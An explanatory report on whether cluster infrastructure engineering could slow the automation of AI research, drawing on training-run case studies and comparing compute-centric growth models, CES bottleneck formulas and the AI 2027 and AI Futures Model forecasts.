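# Infrastructure Engineering as a Bottleneck in Forecasts of Automated AI Research

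## What is infrastructure engineering, and how could it slow down an automated AI lab?

Infrastructure engineering is the work of setting up, launching, monitoring, repairing and optimising AI training runs and experiments on large computing clusters. A cluster consists of many computers, or nodes, on one fast network. In current AI clusters, a node typically holds eight specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). AI companies train their main models on thousands or tens of thousands of these chips at once. They also use computing power for experiments, training models to test whether a change to the method helps. Many experiments fit on a single node, but a large-scale experiment needs many chips working together for days or weeks, and keeping them working together takes dedicated engineering work.

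Several forecasters expect AI systems to take over most of the work of building better AI, which would make progress several times faster or more. The size of the speedup depends on what work people still have to do, and running large computing clusters may be among the last tasks they hand over. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, describes a researcher whose troubleshooting on large clusters would mostly go unpublished, which leaves AI systems less text to learn it from. Owen thought it unclear whether this is a major obstacle.

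### One run from idea to result

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 384 GPUs for about a month. Hugging Face trained the model for release, not just for research, but a research experiment of that size goes through the same stages.

The team wanted to build a strong small model that could run on personal devices. They picked several changes to the architecture of their previous model and a mixture of training text, and tested them in runs of 100 billion tokens (word fragments) before committing to 11 trillion. They then wrote the code and launched the full run, but within hours training speed fell sharply. The cluster's shared storage was too full to hold the 24-terabyte dataset and kept evicting pieces of it mid-run. The engineers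 moved the data onto disks inside each node. A replacement for a broken node would then need an hour and a half to copy the dataset, so they kept a spare node with the data already loaded.

The speed still dropped. The engineers reproduced the drops on a single node, which ruled out broken hardware, and traced them to the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the chips. It built an index that grew with the planned number of training steps, so the index had stayed small in the short test runs. They switched to an older dataloader, but then the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, looked noisy because the older program read long files in order without shuffling the pieces. They reshuffled the data and launched again.

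This time training ran smoothly for two days. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the new model was doing worse on evaluations than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point. A bug in how the software split the model between chips had started each part from the same random numbers instead of different ones. The engineers found it within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the run from zero.

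| Stage | Typical work | Infrastructure engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Choosing what to find out | No |
| Design | Choosing model size, data and comparison runs | Mostly no |
| Code | Writing the change into the training program | Partly: the code that spreads a model over many chips |
| Launch | Reserving nodes, placing data, getting the job to start | Yes |
| Run | Watching speed, loss and hardware | Yes |
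| Fault repair | Finding the cause of a stall or a bad loss, replacing nodes, restarting | Yes |
| Analysis | Deciding what the result means | No, except to rule out a broken run |

The exception in the last row is important because SmolLM3's loss was still falling when the team stopped the run, and a less careful group could have blamed its architectural changes. A disappointing result on a large cluster can come from a wrong hypothesis or a broken machine, and someone has to know enough about both the research and the machines to tell which.

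### What the engineers do

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the work across many. The main methods are called parallelism, and Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* covers them at length. Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the text. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer, pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and context parallelism cuts up long documents. A big run combines several of these, and the best combination changes with the number of chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a 504-GPU cluster managed by the company's own software, gives an example from training a 102-billion-parameter model. Going from 16 to 60 nodes cut training speed from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (presumably per chip), and engineers had to retune the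 split repeatedly to recover the speed.

Engineers also have to find out why a run has stalled. The chips exchange results at every training step, so one slow or dead node holds up all the others, and every machine looks equally idle. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, note that a hung job writes nothing to its logs until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes expires. Their engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one such hang by hand. A loss that jumps or turns into nonsense can be even harder to diagnose. The cause may be bad data, a programming error, or a chip that returns wrong numbers without reporting a fault (silent data corruption). Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe 37 interruptions from numerical faults during a run at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. All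 37 came from seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the visible damage was 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion.

Even a training run that is working properly uses only part of its chips' capacity. Hugging Face tuned SmolLM3's training to reach about 30% of the chips' theoretical maximum, and much infrastructure work consists of raising that figure. In the project that Lablup describes, correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster, and skipping some unnecessary padding gave another 14.5%. Engineers also decide which jobs get which nodes, how many spares to hold back, and which machines to distrust. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators left a node out of a job.

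The people who do all this work have no single job title. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) finds it spread across research engineers, applied scientists and others, so nobody can count infrastructure engineers from a staff list. Anthropic's advertisement for one such job, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, describes debugging everything from hardware and networking to training dynamics, and being on call on evenings and weekends during launches. That job supports the company's production models, and research experiments probably get less round-the-clock attention.

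Ordinary software already does a good part of the repair work. Meta's automation removes many kinds of faulty server without human help, and Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that analyses a hung job in under five seconds. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Increasingly, the problems left for people involve new hardware, new scales, and faults that nobody has seen before.

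### Three ways to hold research back

Infrastructure work can delay the start of a run. In the project Lablup describes, a data-loading fault once stretched start-up to more than eight hours, and SmolLM3 needed several rounds of repair before it trained at full speed. Tests on a few machines do not reliably prevent such delays. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared at 60 nodes but not in tests on two to four, and diagnosing it took joint monitoring by five organisations. Even an AI system that writes flawless experiment code in a minute would not encounter a fault like that until the job started at full size.

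Failures also waste chip time during a training run. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes. Normally every chip then stops and restarts together, which takes up to 10 of those minutes, so the cluster trains only 44% of the time. They redesigned the system so that only the affected group of chips restarts, which raised the figure to 80%. This engineering change lets the same hardware do 1.8 times as much training.

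Only the very largest jobs lose that much, though. Meta's 32,000-GPU run already spent 95% to 97% of its time training, and Wan and colleagues report 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Meta's run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, an experiment on 1,000 GPUs would stop about twice a week. Mature tools therefore keep this kind of waste small for most experiments, but it returns whenever a company moves to a new cluster size or chip generation.

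The remaining limit is how many large runs a team can look after at once, which nobody seems to have measured directly. There are hints that the workload is heavy. Among the researchers Owen interviewed, only those close to large-scale experiments called running them a serious challenge, and one described "babysitting training runs" as labour-intensive. Wan and colleagues show a 1,000-GPU job that was split into 28 separate runs over ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept stopping it to install improvements. But Hugging Face reckons that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 GPUs in 2024.

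Engineers' time limits the number of runs only if it runs out before the chips do, which is more likely with medium-sized experiments than with enormous ones. As an invented example, suppose each large run takes a quarter of one engineer's time. Twenty engineers can then tend 80 runs, so if AI researchers propose 800, most of the runs have to wait. But if each run also needs 2% of the company's experiment compute (the computing power it sets aside for research), the chips are full at 50 runs and the engineers have time to spare.

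### Two formulas for a bottleneck

Amdahl's law is the simplest way to quantify such a constraint. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of that work instantaneous. The other 10 days remain, so the project finishes 10 times faster, and no further improvement in the automated part would speed it up. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The law assumes the remaining 10 days are fixed, but a company could shorten them by moving its idle programmers into cluster work or by doing some of that work in parallel with the rest.

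Economists have a more flexible tool, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which combines two inputs K and L into an output Y:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research, with K as compute, L as the amount of AI research labour and Y as the pace of software progress. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each input. The number ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other:

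- With rho below 0 the inputs are complements. If labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, output climbs towards a ceiling and stops there.
- At 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. There is no ceiling, but each doubling of labour yields less than a doubling of output.
- With rho above 0 the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having none of the other.

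When compute stays at 1, the maximum speed is a^(1/ρ) times today's pace. With equal weights (a = 0.5), that is 32 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times for ρ = −0.4.

Amdahl's law is the CES function with rho set to −1. If K is the tenth of the work that AI has not sped up, then a is 0.1 and the ceiling is 10, as before. If rho is −0.2 instead, the ceiling is 100,000. We therefore learn little from knowing that people still do a tenth of the work, unless we also know how much a great abundance of everything else can make up for that tenth. A lab could compensate for slow infrastructure work in some obvious ways, such as running smaller experiments or writing better diagnostic tools, but it is unclear how much these would help.

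The ways infrastructure work slows research also enter this formula at different places. Wasted chip time acts like a smaller K. A shortage of people to tend runs acts like a smaller L, or like a third input that the formula leaves out. A late start is harder to place because the CES function relates amounts of input to a rate of output and does not include how long any one experiment takes to return results.

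Two other terms recur in the forecasts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing, effective compute doubles without any new chips. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. AI systems improve the software, which makes them smarter or more numerous, so they improve it even faster. Most of the debate about whether this could happen is about the fixed stock of chips, which experiments need, and much less of it is about the people who keep those chips usable.

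Part of the reason is that forecasts tend to treat "coding" or "research tasks" as one block that speeds up together. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, and its successor, the AI Futures Model, broadly do this. The block includes both writing a new training method, which AI systems already do well, and finding the one server among thousands that is quietly corrupting a run. If AI comes to do the first kind of work many times faster than people while people still do the second at their own pace, how much of the predicted speedup is left, and for how long?

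## How do compute-centric growth models represent experiments and the people who run them?

Compute-centric growth models are economic simulations in which the computing power used to train AI determines how much human work AI can do. Tom Davidson built one of the best known, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023 while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) borrows several of its parts and adds a fuller account of investment. Each includes a formula for how fast AI software improves, which requires assumptions about who does the research and with what equipment. Neither represents infrastructure engineering separately, so their implications for it follow from assumptions that their builders made for other reasons.

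### One scale for every task

In the Full Takeoff Model, the size of a training run is the computing it would have taken with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) calculates this by multiplying the dollars spent on computing for the run, the computing each dollar buys, and the efficiency of current algorithms relative to 2020's. Davidson's median guess was that a run of 10^36 operations would produce AI able to do essentially all cognitive work. The largest run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24.

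AI takes over many tasks before that point. Davidson weights every cognitive task by what people earned from it in 2020, and estimates that AI could do 20% of them with one ten-thousandth of the effective compute needed for all of them. Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and the model interpolates the requirements for the shares in between. The evidence for the ratio is thin. Differences in how soon language models master different benchmarks suggested a gap of about 100,000, while the correlation between brain size and IQ suggested 100 to 1,000. Davidson would not have been surprised by a gap of 10 or of 100 million.

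*GATE* works the same way with a simpler curve. AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start, and this share stays fixed until the largest run reaches roughly 10^30.5 operations. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of the run's size until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5.

In both models, then, infrastructure engineering can be automated later than other tasks only if it needs more effective compute, and the delay is short if compute requirements rise smoothly across tasks. If research tasks followed *GATE*'s default line, automating the last 5% would take about twice the effective compute needed for the first 95%. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period. At fivefold growth, the last 5% would be automated about six months after the rest.

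A user who thinks the last tasks are harder than that can widen the gap, but the Full Takeoff Model's code ties the difficulty of the easiest tasks to the same setting. If full automation becomes 1,000 times harder while the 20% mark stays where it was, the first few per cent of tasks become easier, and the surge of investment that follows their automation comes about two and a half years sooner. The setting is therefore a poor way to represent a single kind of work that is hard to automate.

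Davidson lists features that make a task easy for AI, including plentiful demonstrations, short training episodes, answers that are easy to check, and mistakes that do little harm. Cluster work lacks most of these features, which suggests that infrastructure engineering might be among the last tasks to be automated. Engineers publish little of their troubleshooting, a run can last for weeks, and a wrong decision can idle thousands of chips. Fixes for simple faults are easier to check, though, since a repaired job either runs or doesn't.

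The *Takeoff speeds report*, however, gives a reason to expect that jobs which lag in automation will be automated together. Suppose there are 100 small tasks and every job uses 90 of them, so that any two jobs overlap heavily, and that AI is too awkward to use in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. Most jobs will then go from almost no automation to full automation at about the same time. Running a cluster does share a lot with ordinary programming, such as reading logs and editing configuration files. But the argument fails if the work they don't share, such as recognising a fault that appears only at full scale, turns out to be much harder to automate.

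Davidson counts a task as one AI can readily perform if organisations could profitably fit AI into the work within a year of making it a priority. That allowance is reasonable for the wider economy. But in a lab whose research is already moving several times faster than before, a year spent fitting AI into cluster operations would be a serious delay, and the task would count as automatable in the model from the start of that year.

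### What happened to the dates

The Full Takeoff Model's dates are now mainly of historical interest. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work, and a median of 3.6 years to get there from AI that could do 20% of it. In his own estimates, Davidson put about 50% on this gap being less than three years for the economy as a whole, but only about 30% for AI research, which he expected to reach its 20% mark earlier. On that view, AI research would probably spend more than three years partly automated, which is long enough for one kind of human work to become a bottleneck.

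Later measurements mostly moved the forecast dates earlier. Davidson assumed that software efficiency would grow at about 31% a year, doubling every 2.2 years, even after investment surged. *GATE* starts at 70%, or a doubling every year, and cites studies in which the computing needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. In one of Davidson's worked examples, which excludes automation, spending on training grows at 30% a year and both hardware and software improve at 40%. Those rates would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 8.4 years. Raising the software figure to 70% cuts this to 6.6 years.

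The largest known training run had also grown to about 5 × 10^25 operations by the time Epoch AI set its model's defaults, but the training compute assumed necessary for full automation had not changed. In both models, that figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI training with biological brains and evolution, and it remains the least certain input to either. Epoch AI describes its model's outputs as conditional on the settings, not as the organisation's forecasts, and recommends the model for studying broad patterns.

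### What goes into software research

The two models put the ingredients of a large experiment in different places.

| Ingredient | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Labour | Part of research spending |
| AI researchers | Effective compute | Part of research spending |
| Chips for experiments | Probably capital, with other equipment | No separate entry |
| Infrastructure engineers | Part of labour | Part of the cost of large clusters |

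The Full Takeoff Model has three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, all three take capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term as inputs. The effective compute runs copies of AI on the tasks AI can do. Experiments are harder to place, but Davidson has mentioned them as an example of tasks done with equipment, which suggests they count as capital. The model doesn't distinguish tasks by the size of experiment they need, so it treats a test on one node and a month-long run on ten thousand chips as the same kind of research.

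In Davidson's model, each doubling of total research effort to date produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Davidson measured that effort in inflation-adjusted dollars and estimated its past growth from the number of people publishing machine-learning papers, adjusted for salaries. This count leaves out engineers who keep the cluster running but do not publish.

*GATE* goes further and drops workers from research altogether. Its formula for the growth rate of software efficiency is

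growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is the current efficiency, I is annual spending on software research, and θ is a constant that matches the formula to recent progress. The default φ of 0.32 makes further gains harder as efficiency rises. The default λ of 0.14 makes extra money a weak lever, since software would improve twice as fast only if spending rose about 140 times. Epoch's starting figure of $5 billion a year comes from a guess of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, based loosely on another count of paper authors. It therefore covers salaries and leaves out the chips the researchers use.

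Epoch suggests that anyone who believes in human bottlenecks can lower λ. That would work for a permanent bottleneck. But λ is a constant, so the lower value would keep slowing research even after AI had learned to run the clusters.

*GATE*'s compute budget also omits experiments, covering only training the largest model and running AI workers. *GATE* adds compute to the largest training run continuously instead of simulating separate runs, on the grounds that budgets grow so fast that the latest additions dominate the total. This is sensible for a simulation that covers decades, but it leaves out the work of launching, diagnosing and restarting runs.

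The model's closest equivalent to an infrastructure delay is the adjustment cost, which makes chips more expensive when the economy buys them quickly. With the default settings, adding half the existing stock of chips in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the normal price. Epoch based this on the chip supply chain, where a new factory takes about two years to build. Specialised staff appear only in a list of reasons why large clusters cost more than single chips. Spending more can therefore overcome the delay, and the chips are fully useful once bought. This differs from the problem Lablup's engineers had with a storage system that failed only when all 60 nodes were running.

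### How far one slow task can hold back the rest

Both models combine automated and human tasks with the CES function, now applied to a long list of tasks instead of two inputs. If T is the amount of each task that gets done, then

Y = (average of T^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

When rho is below 0, the average depends mostly on the tasks that get done least. *GATE* applies the formula to goods and services across the whole economy, and the Full Takeoff Model applies it to research too.

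Davidson says this choice makes takeoff slower than the Cobb-Douglas formula would because "you get more bottlenecked by the tasks AI still can't perform". He chose values of rho that constrain the economy much more than research. With physical capital and technology fixed, unlimited thinking would raise world output only about fourfold. But he judged that billions of copies of the smartest people, running at 100 times human speed, could speed up research a great deal.

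That thought experiment fairly tests how much research depends on equipment. It is little help in understanding a lagging human task, because the billions of fast copies would also do the infrastructure engineering. In the relevant case, brilliant, tireless programmers still have to wait for a person to find the broken server. *GATE*'s default rho of −0.65 is no more relevant, because it comes from studies of how whole economies substitute between inputs. Economists have also tried to estimate rho for AI labs directly, but mostly for the trade-off between researchers and chips.

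Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take the bottleneck idea furthest, with a model of economic growth in which every task is essential. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". If the output of every task but one were infinite, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. They also estimated what would have happened in the US private business sector if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower, so most of the historical gain came from machines taking over more tasks.

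In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, machines automate the production of ideas as well as goods. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. An earlier version of the paper also included a case in which people keep a small set of tasks forever. Long-run growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, but output per person over the first 75 years was much the same as in the cases with fuller automation.

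This suggests that a small share of infrastructure engineering left to humans could eventually limit the speed of research, but might make little difference for a long time before that. How long depends on how quickly other tasks speed up, which may happen far faster in AI labs than in the simulated economy. The historical figures are also uncertain, since Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT and warn that their numbers may change.

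Their model has no single scale of effective compute. Instead, a firm automates a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. This allows for a delay that the other two models miss. A lab might keep people in charge of a large cluster after AI could do the job, because a few salaries cost little compared with a month of computing that might otherwise be wasted.

### Where the freed workers go

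In the Full Takeoff Model, when AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it move at once to tasks that AI cannot do. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of writing emails. Once AI produces slightly more emails than people used to, everyone spends that time on something else. Workers also move freely between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, and in *GATE* by default.

The assumption that freed workers can move to the remaining tasks greatly weakens a bottleneck, and the CES formula shows by how much. Suppose first that AI does a share f of the tasks in unlimited amounts, while people do the rest as before. If ρ is below 0, the automated tasks drop out of the average, and output is (1 − f)^(1/ρ) times its old level. In an example from *GATE*, a third of tasks are automated and ρ is −0.5, so output rises to 2.25 times its old level. If the freed workers then move, each remaining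 task gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people, and output rises by that factor again, to about 3.4 times its old level.

The extra factor is the same for every rho below 0, and it grows as fewer tasks remain. If infrastructure engineering is the last tenth of research work, moving everyone into it raises the ceiling tenfold, from 10 times faster to 100 times faster in the Amdahl example of a 100-day project. Taken literally, this means a lab with 50 infrastructure engineers and 450 other staff soon has 500 infrastructure engineers, all as good as the first 50.

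The same arithmetic applies to Davidson's early estimates. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Moving the freed staff to the remaining tasks would by itself put 1.25 or 1.67 times as many people on each one, so reassigning people could account for most of the predicted gain.

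Davidson has called instant reallocation unrealistic and agreed that delays would slow takeoff. He expected the delays to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because AI would probably take over parts of research jobs rather than whole jobs. Piskala's finding that infrastructure work is spread across several kinds of job gives this some support, since it means that many of the people freed from programming already do some infrastructure work. But finding the one faulty machine behind a stalled run takes experience, and people may not have time to gain it in the first months of an AI-driven speedup.

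To replace all the people at a task, AI has to produce more than they do. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that AI has to produce even more if earlier automation has already pushed more people into that task. Moving programmers into cluster work would therefore ease the bottleneck at first, but it would also raise the amount of cluster work that AI has to do before it can take over entirely.

Epoch AI lets users of *GATE* stop workers from moving between tasks, as one of three optional additions to the model. Each worker then stays at a single task for life, and the number at each task changes only with population. This option applies to the world's 3.6 billion workers, not to infrastructure engineers specifically. *GATE* measures the input to software research in dollars, so the option affects that research only by changing how much the world economy has to invest. Epoch AI expects the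 effect on economic growth to be modest in most cases. It also acknowledges that turning reallocation on or off leaves out everything in between, including the time people need to retrain, which is the case that matters most to a lab.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Even a perfectly flexible workforce might not help if the remaining work has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models miss this. They include diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, but they still allow any pace given enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements,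 then install and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds a second input, called parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the technology improves:

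- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, progress explodes as in the standard models.
- If it improves faster than the research frontier but more slowly than the number of researchers, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

Trammell's example of the technology is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Infrastructure engineering seems to belong in the same category, since good scheduling and automatic repair let a lab run more experiments at once. If so, a lag in infrastructure engineering is worse than the CES models suggest. In those models, more of other kinds of work can usually make up for part of a shortage. But once this technology is the limit, more AI researchers add nothing until someone improves the tools. Moving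 programmers to that work could help, though building the tools also takes time.

Experiments are also limited by what Trammell calls serial depth. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs in parallel but shortens each run only up to a point. *GATE* lists the same problem among its limitations. Better infrastructure can remove stalls and restarts, but not the need to run these steps in order.

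How much any of this matters is an open question, because the argument shows that a ceiling must exist but not that labs are near it. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and that AI systems may prove much easier to coordinate than people. To locate the ceiling, Trammell suggests giving growing numbers of AI agents a fixed period to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This would measure how much the agents duplicate each other's work, but a test on such a small model would reveal little about the limits of running large clusters.

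## What do AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model assume about running experiments?

AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model describe research inside one leading AI company, so they come much closer to the daily work of running experiments than the economic models do. But each puts that work in the same category as writing code and forecasts a single date when AI can do everything in the category. Some of the same people worked on both, and the AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 forecasts in December 2025.

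### Writing and running experiments as one job

AI 2027 is based partly on two technical forecasts from April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how quickly AI improves after that. A superhuman coder is an AI system that finishes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers. Only the time to finish a task counts, so an AI that writes code at an ordinary speed but makes fewer false starts could qualify.

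Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into two activities. Experiment selection means having ideas, deciding which to test and interpreting the results. Experiment implementation means "coding up, running and monitoring experiments". The superhuman coder does all of the implementation, which would include the storage and dataloader repairs in Hugging Face's SmolLM3 project as well as writing the training code. As written, the milestone therefore includes infrastructure engineering, although not everyone reads it that way.

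The two authors expect AI to master implementation before experiment selection because examples of code are plentiful, and because checking whether code works is easier than checking whether an experiment was worth running. Both reasons apply less to cluster work than to writing code, as does Davidson's list of what makes a task easy for AI. A practice problem that needs a thousand chips also costs far more to set up than one that needs a few unit tests.

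Lifland and Jurkovic come closer to addressing infrastructure in one of their two methods for forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive. They start from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as writing training scripts and making code run faster, on which human experts worked for up to eight hours. They then list what an AI would still lack after mastering those tasks and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap. They give their estimates alongside those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

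| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

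The example of interacting projects is a large-scale training pipeline joined to an experiment pipeline and a data analysis pipeline. This is the item on the list closest to infrastructure engineering, and it has some of the smallest numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic expected an AI that could handle long tasks and large codebases to have little left to learn there. They also expected specialisation to be quick, because adapting a model to a particular use usually is.

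This is reasonable if a training pipeline is mainly a large body of code. But if dealing with faults that appear only at full scale, like Lablup's storage bottleneck, is much harder for AI than ordinary programming, the extra time should be counted in the last row. Lifland's 80% range for that row is 1 to 30 months, which allows for a long delay but isn't evidence that one is likely.

### Where the fivefold speedup comes from

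Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the effect of each milestone with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without. At a multiplier of 5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The comparison assumes the company's computing power stays roughly the same.

AI 2027 guesses that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times faster than the company's engineers do, but it sets the multiplier on AI research progress at only 5. The multiplier is lower because research also involves waiting for experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to try next, and superhuman coders do not speed those up much.

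In their account of a typical month at an AI company, faster coding has a limited effect. Most of the computing power goes into the next big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with tiny test runs in between to catch bugs, and the best ideas move up to larger scales. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. Faster coders therefore find few idle chips to use, and the gains have to come from making better use of the busy ones.

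Kokotajlo and Lifland break those gains into five factors. They do not separate out infrastructure work, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each factor involves.

| Factor | Speedup | What changes | Does AI have to do infrastructure work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | The company can concentrate its chips on the most valuable project | Yes, if the project uses them for larger runs |
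| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | Teams find ways to test ideas with less computing | Hardly |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | AI checks experiments beforehand, watches them, stops them early and uses the chips more fully | Mostly |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | Each run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | Hardly |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | No |

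Flexible prioritisation is the largest factor. Suppose a company's best team normally gets 20% of the experiment compute. With all of the compute, the team would work perhaps 1.5 times faster today, because it couldn't make good use of most of the chips while people wrote the next experiment. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended, so the team could work about five times faster.

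That reasoning assumes an experiment can start once its code is ready. This is nearly true for single-node experiments, since scheduling software can place them on whatever machines are free. But if a team wants all those chips for one run five times the usual size, someone has to divide the model differently, place the data and find the faulty nodes.

The "less waste" factor depends more directly on infrastructure work. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching. An AI that noticed a failure at once could save hours of chip time. They also list higher utilisation, which involves the sort of tuning that Lablup's engineers did. Testing the code for bugs before launch is closer to ordinary programming, so AIs would still reduce some waste even if people kept control of the clusters.

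The five factors combine to a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, which the authors lower to 5. Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale gives almost exactly the same result. Removing the "less waste" factor reduces the product to 3.8, and removing flexible prioritisation as well reduces it to 1.8. Removing these factors entirely is an extreme case, because people would still run experiments as well as they do now and AI would help them. But most of the predicted speedup comes from these two factors, which depend most on somebody running the cluster well.

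Kokotajlo and Lifland emphasise that the fivefold figure is a guess, and there is some evidence that their method produces high numbers. They tried it on their next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing experiments. The factors multiplied to 417. They thought this was too high and instead used 25, which they based mainly on surveys of researchers.

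They also cite a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The five considered a hypothetical company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of how much faster AI would progress averaged about 5 times, but their estimates for separate factors multiplied to about 14 times. One likely reason is that the factors overlap. If better scheduling has already given wasted chip time to another project, stopping a failed run early cannot save the same time again.

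Other omissions could make 5 too low. The five factors don't account for the possibility that superhuman coders might help choose experiments or build better training environments for new models.

The multiplier determines how long the next stage lasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. People working alone would probably then need about four years to build a superhuman AI researcher, but with AI help the median falls to about four months. If handing over cluster operations took the full year that Davidson allowed for fitting AI into a job, people would still be running the clusters when those four months ended, and research might not have reached the full fivefold speedup by then.

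### From coding labor to software progress

The AI Futures Model replaces the single guess of 5 with equations. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The exact test removes all the human coders and lets the AI use 5% of the company's computing power. To pass, the AI must keep the project going as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind both forecasts, simplifies the test to whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both tests are easier to pass than the one for a superhuman coder, which has to be 30 times faster than the best engineer.

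The model starts with coding labor, meaning all the human and AI work that goes into implementing experiments. It divides this into a continuous range of tasks. The amount of work done on task i is

G_i = H_i + e_i × A_i

where H_i is the human labour on the task, A_i is the computing power spent on AI coders for it, and e_i is how much work they get out of each unit of computing. For each task, e_i is zero until effective compute reaches a certain threshold. After that the AI can do the task, and it gets more efficient as effective compute grows further. The CES function then combines the tasks:

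L = (average of G_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

*GATE* uses this formula for the whole economy, but with a rho of −0.65. At −2, plenty of work on some tasks makes up less for a shortage on others than it does at −0.65. If AI does nine-tenths of the coding tasks in unlimited amounts while the people on the other tenth carry on as before, coding labor rises only 3.2-fold.

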